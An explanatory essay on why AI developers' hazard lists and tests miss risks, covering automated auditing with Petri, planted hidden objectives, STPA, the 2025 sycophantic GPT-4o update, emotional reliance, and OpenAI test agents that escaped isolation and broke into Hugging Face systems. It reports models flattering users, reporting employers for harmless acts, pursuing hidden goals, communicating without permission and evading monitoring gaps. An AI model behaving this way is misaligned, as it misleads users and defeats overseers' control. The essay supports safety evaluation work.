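In open-ended red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave without following a fixed set of questions. When OpenAI tested the voice version of GPT-4o in 2024, red-teamers and other early users sometimes spoke to it as if they had formed a bond with it. One told the model that it was their last day together. A fixed set of questions about weapons or hacking would not have revealed this, because the evidence was in what the user said. A company can check the coverage of its red-teaming by having two teams from different professions test the same model independently and comparing what they find.

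Automated audits reduce the work of searching for unlisted hazards. Anthropic released Petri, a tool for such audits, in October 2025. As *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains, one AI model acts as an auditor and invents a situation for the model under test, including the user messages and tool results. A third model judges the conversation. In Anthropic's first trial, some of the 14 models tested tried to report their employer even for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. A fixed test of whether models report fraud would probably have missed this behavior.

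The auditor still needs a starting point. In one experiment in *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers used Petri to audit each version of a model 1,500 times, in conversations of up to 30 turns. They used 100 starting instructions for each of 15 named types of failure. The researchers warn that results within a type resemble each other, so the 1,500 audits aren't independent. For someone looking for unlisted hazards, the number of types is probably more informative than the number of audits, although a conversation can wander away from its starting instruction. *Audit tools of the trade* reports that results can also depend on the background material the auditor receives.

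A low score from one audit tool can also result from faulty measurement. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri, which simulates the tools a model uses, with a new auditor that works with real software agents. On a scale of harm and risk, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13 with Petri and 82 with the new tool. When the researchers gave Petri the new tool's tasks and a stronger auditor model, the best score was still about 13, so Petri's task list didn't explain the gap. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to their specially trained auditor and the software around it. Someone who had seen only Petri's score would have thought the model much safer, though the researchers were testing their own tool and an independent comparison would be useful.

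Researchers can check an audit by planting a fault and seeing whether the auditors find it. In March 2025, a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. Planted objectives have the same limits as planted defects in a program, so the result may overstate how well the teams would find an objective that nobody had planted.

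STPA is a more systematic method that looks for unsafe control actions, such as a monitor acting too late to pause an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a scenario from a published sketch of a safety case. He found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss, and he recommends using it to check the coverage of existing tests and thresholds. He also expects language models to do more of the analysis, which would save experts' time. The method's coverage depends on the diagram it starts from, so a second analyst should draw the diagram independently. If both analysts leave out the computers on which the company runs its tests, neither will look for hazards there.

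A company can also find new hazards by letting a few people use a model before everyone else does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. One lesson was that a monitor has to consider what a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and found that models with better results on them also behaved more safely in use.

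thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praises the pause but compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. After each patch, a model will pass tests for every failure anyone has seen, and its developers may grow more confident although the unseen failures are still there. The new tests are worth having, but a better sign of progress would be several rounds of varied use in which nobody found a new kind of failure.

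### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said in its account of 2 May that its standard tests had looked good and that a trial with a small group of users had suggested people liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway and later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

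OpenAI had listed this hazard but had not tested for it. Its published guidelines already told its models not to be sycophantic, and staff had discussed the problem before. The testers' unease also shows that an open-ended search can detect a problem and still fail to change a decision. The testers had only a vague impression to set against the figures of those who favoured release.

An inability argument couldn't have helped here, because any chatbot can flatter. Finding out how often this one would flatter required testing its typical behavior rather than its abilities.

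### Emotional reliance

OpenAI had already named a second hazard in GPT-4o's system card, its August 2024 report on the model's tests. The company described users who seemed to bond with the model's voice, warned that people might come to rely on the model emotionally, and called for further study. It published research on the subject with the MIT Media Lab in March 2025, but did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

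So this hazard too was listed, but the standard tests didn't cover it for more than a year. This case is harder to judge than sycophancy, because reliance may develop over weeks, which makes it difficult to test in a single conversation, and because OpenAI was studying it in the meantime.

Heightened attachment to ChatGPT was also rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of it. A trial with 1,000 users would include only one or two such people, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so roughly 1.2 million were affected by that estimate. A company that treats a trial with no observed cases as evidence that nobody is at risk will be wrong about a hazard like this, even if the hazard is on its list.

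### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hacking had been on OpenAI's list of severe risks since 2023.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company hadn't extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. The models in the test ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that reduce harmful actions by its customers' models. OpenAI also monitored the reasoning that models write before they act in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It had concentrated on the settings it considered riskiest. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its newer system uses roughly 20% as much as the models it monitors.

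OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 had a similar boundary. The company wrote that its risk processes applied to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern was that a model might get around oversight. Hacking was therefore listed as a hazard for deployment but not, or not fully, for testing. A reader could have found hacking on the list, along with a test for it and safeguards against it, and still not have learned that the safeguards were missing during the test.

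Good measurement can make this problem worse. To find out what a model can do, testers remove its safeguards and give it tools. This supports the third premise of the inability argument, but it also means the model may be more dangerous during the test than after release. Even a correct conclusion that the model is safe to deploy comes too late to prevent harm during the test.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. It also says its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Both estimates come from tests run after the event, when the company knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if people had acted on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several earlier signs. In late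 May, about six weeks before the breach, one team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Since people at OpenAI already knew about at least part of the hazard, a longer list of hazards might have changed less than a rule about who had to respond.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a broader change, with safeguards applied earlier in training and to more internal testing, rather than mainly before public release.

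### How often do lists miss serious hazards?

These cases became public because something went wrong and OpenAI wrote about it. They show that a hazard can get past a company's tests, but not how often that happens. Ten reported misses would be half of the known serious hazards if tests caught another ten in the same period, but 1% if they caught another 990. When a test catches a hazard and the company fixes it before release, there is often no incident to report. Neither count includes hazards that nobody has noticed yet.

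To estimate the rate, someone would have to save each company's list and test results before a release, follow the model for years, and record every serious harm in the same way for every company. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing incident records suffer from selective reporting and often lack detail about what the AI system did. For catastrophes, the evidence needed to validate a list would come from the events the list is meant to help prevent.

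A clean record doesn't rule out unlisted hazards either. If companies had released 40 powerful models without a catastrophe from such a hazard, the rule of three would still allow a risk of up to 7.5% per release. That limit holds only if the next model resembles the last 40, but developers build each new model to do things the earlier ones couldn't.
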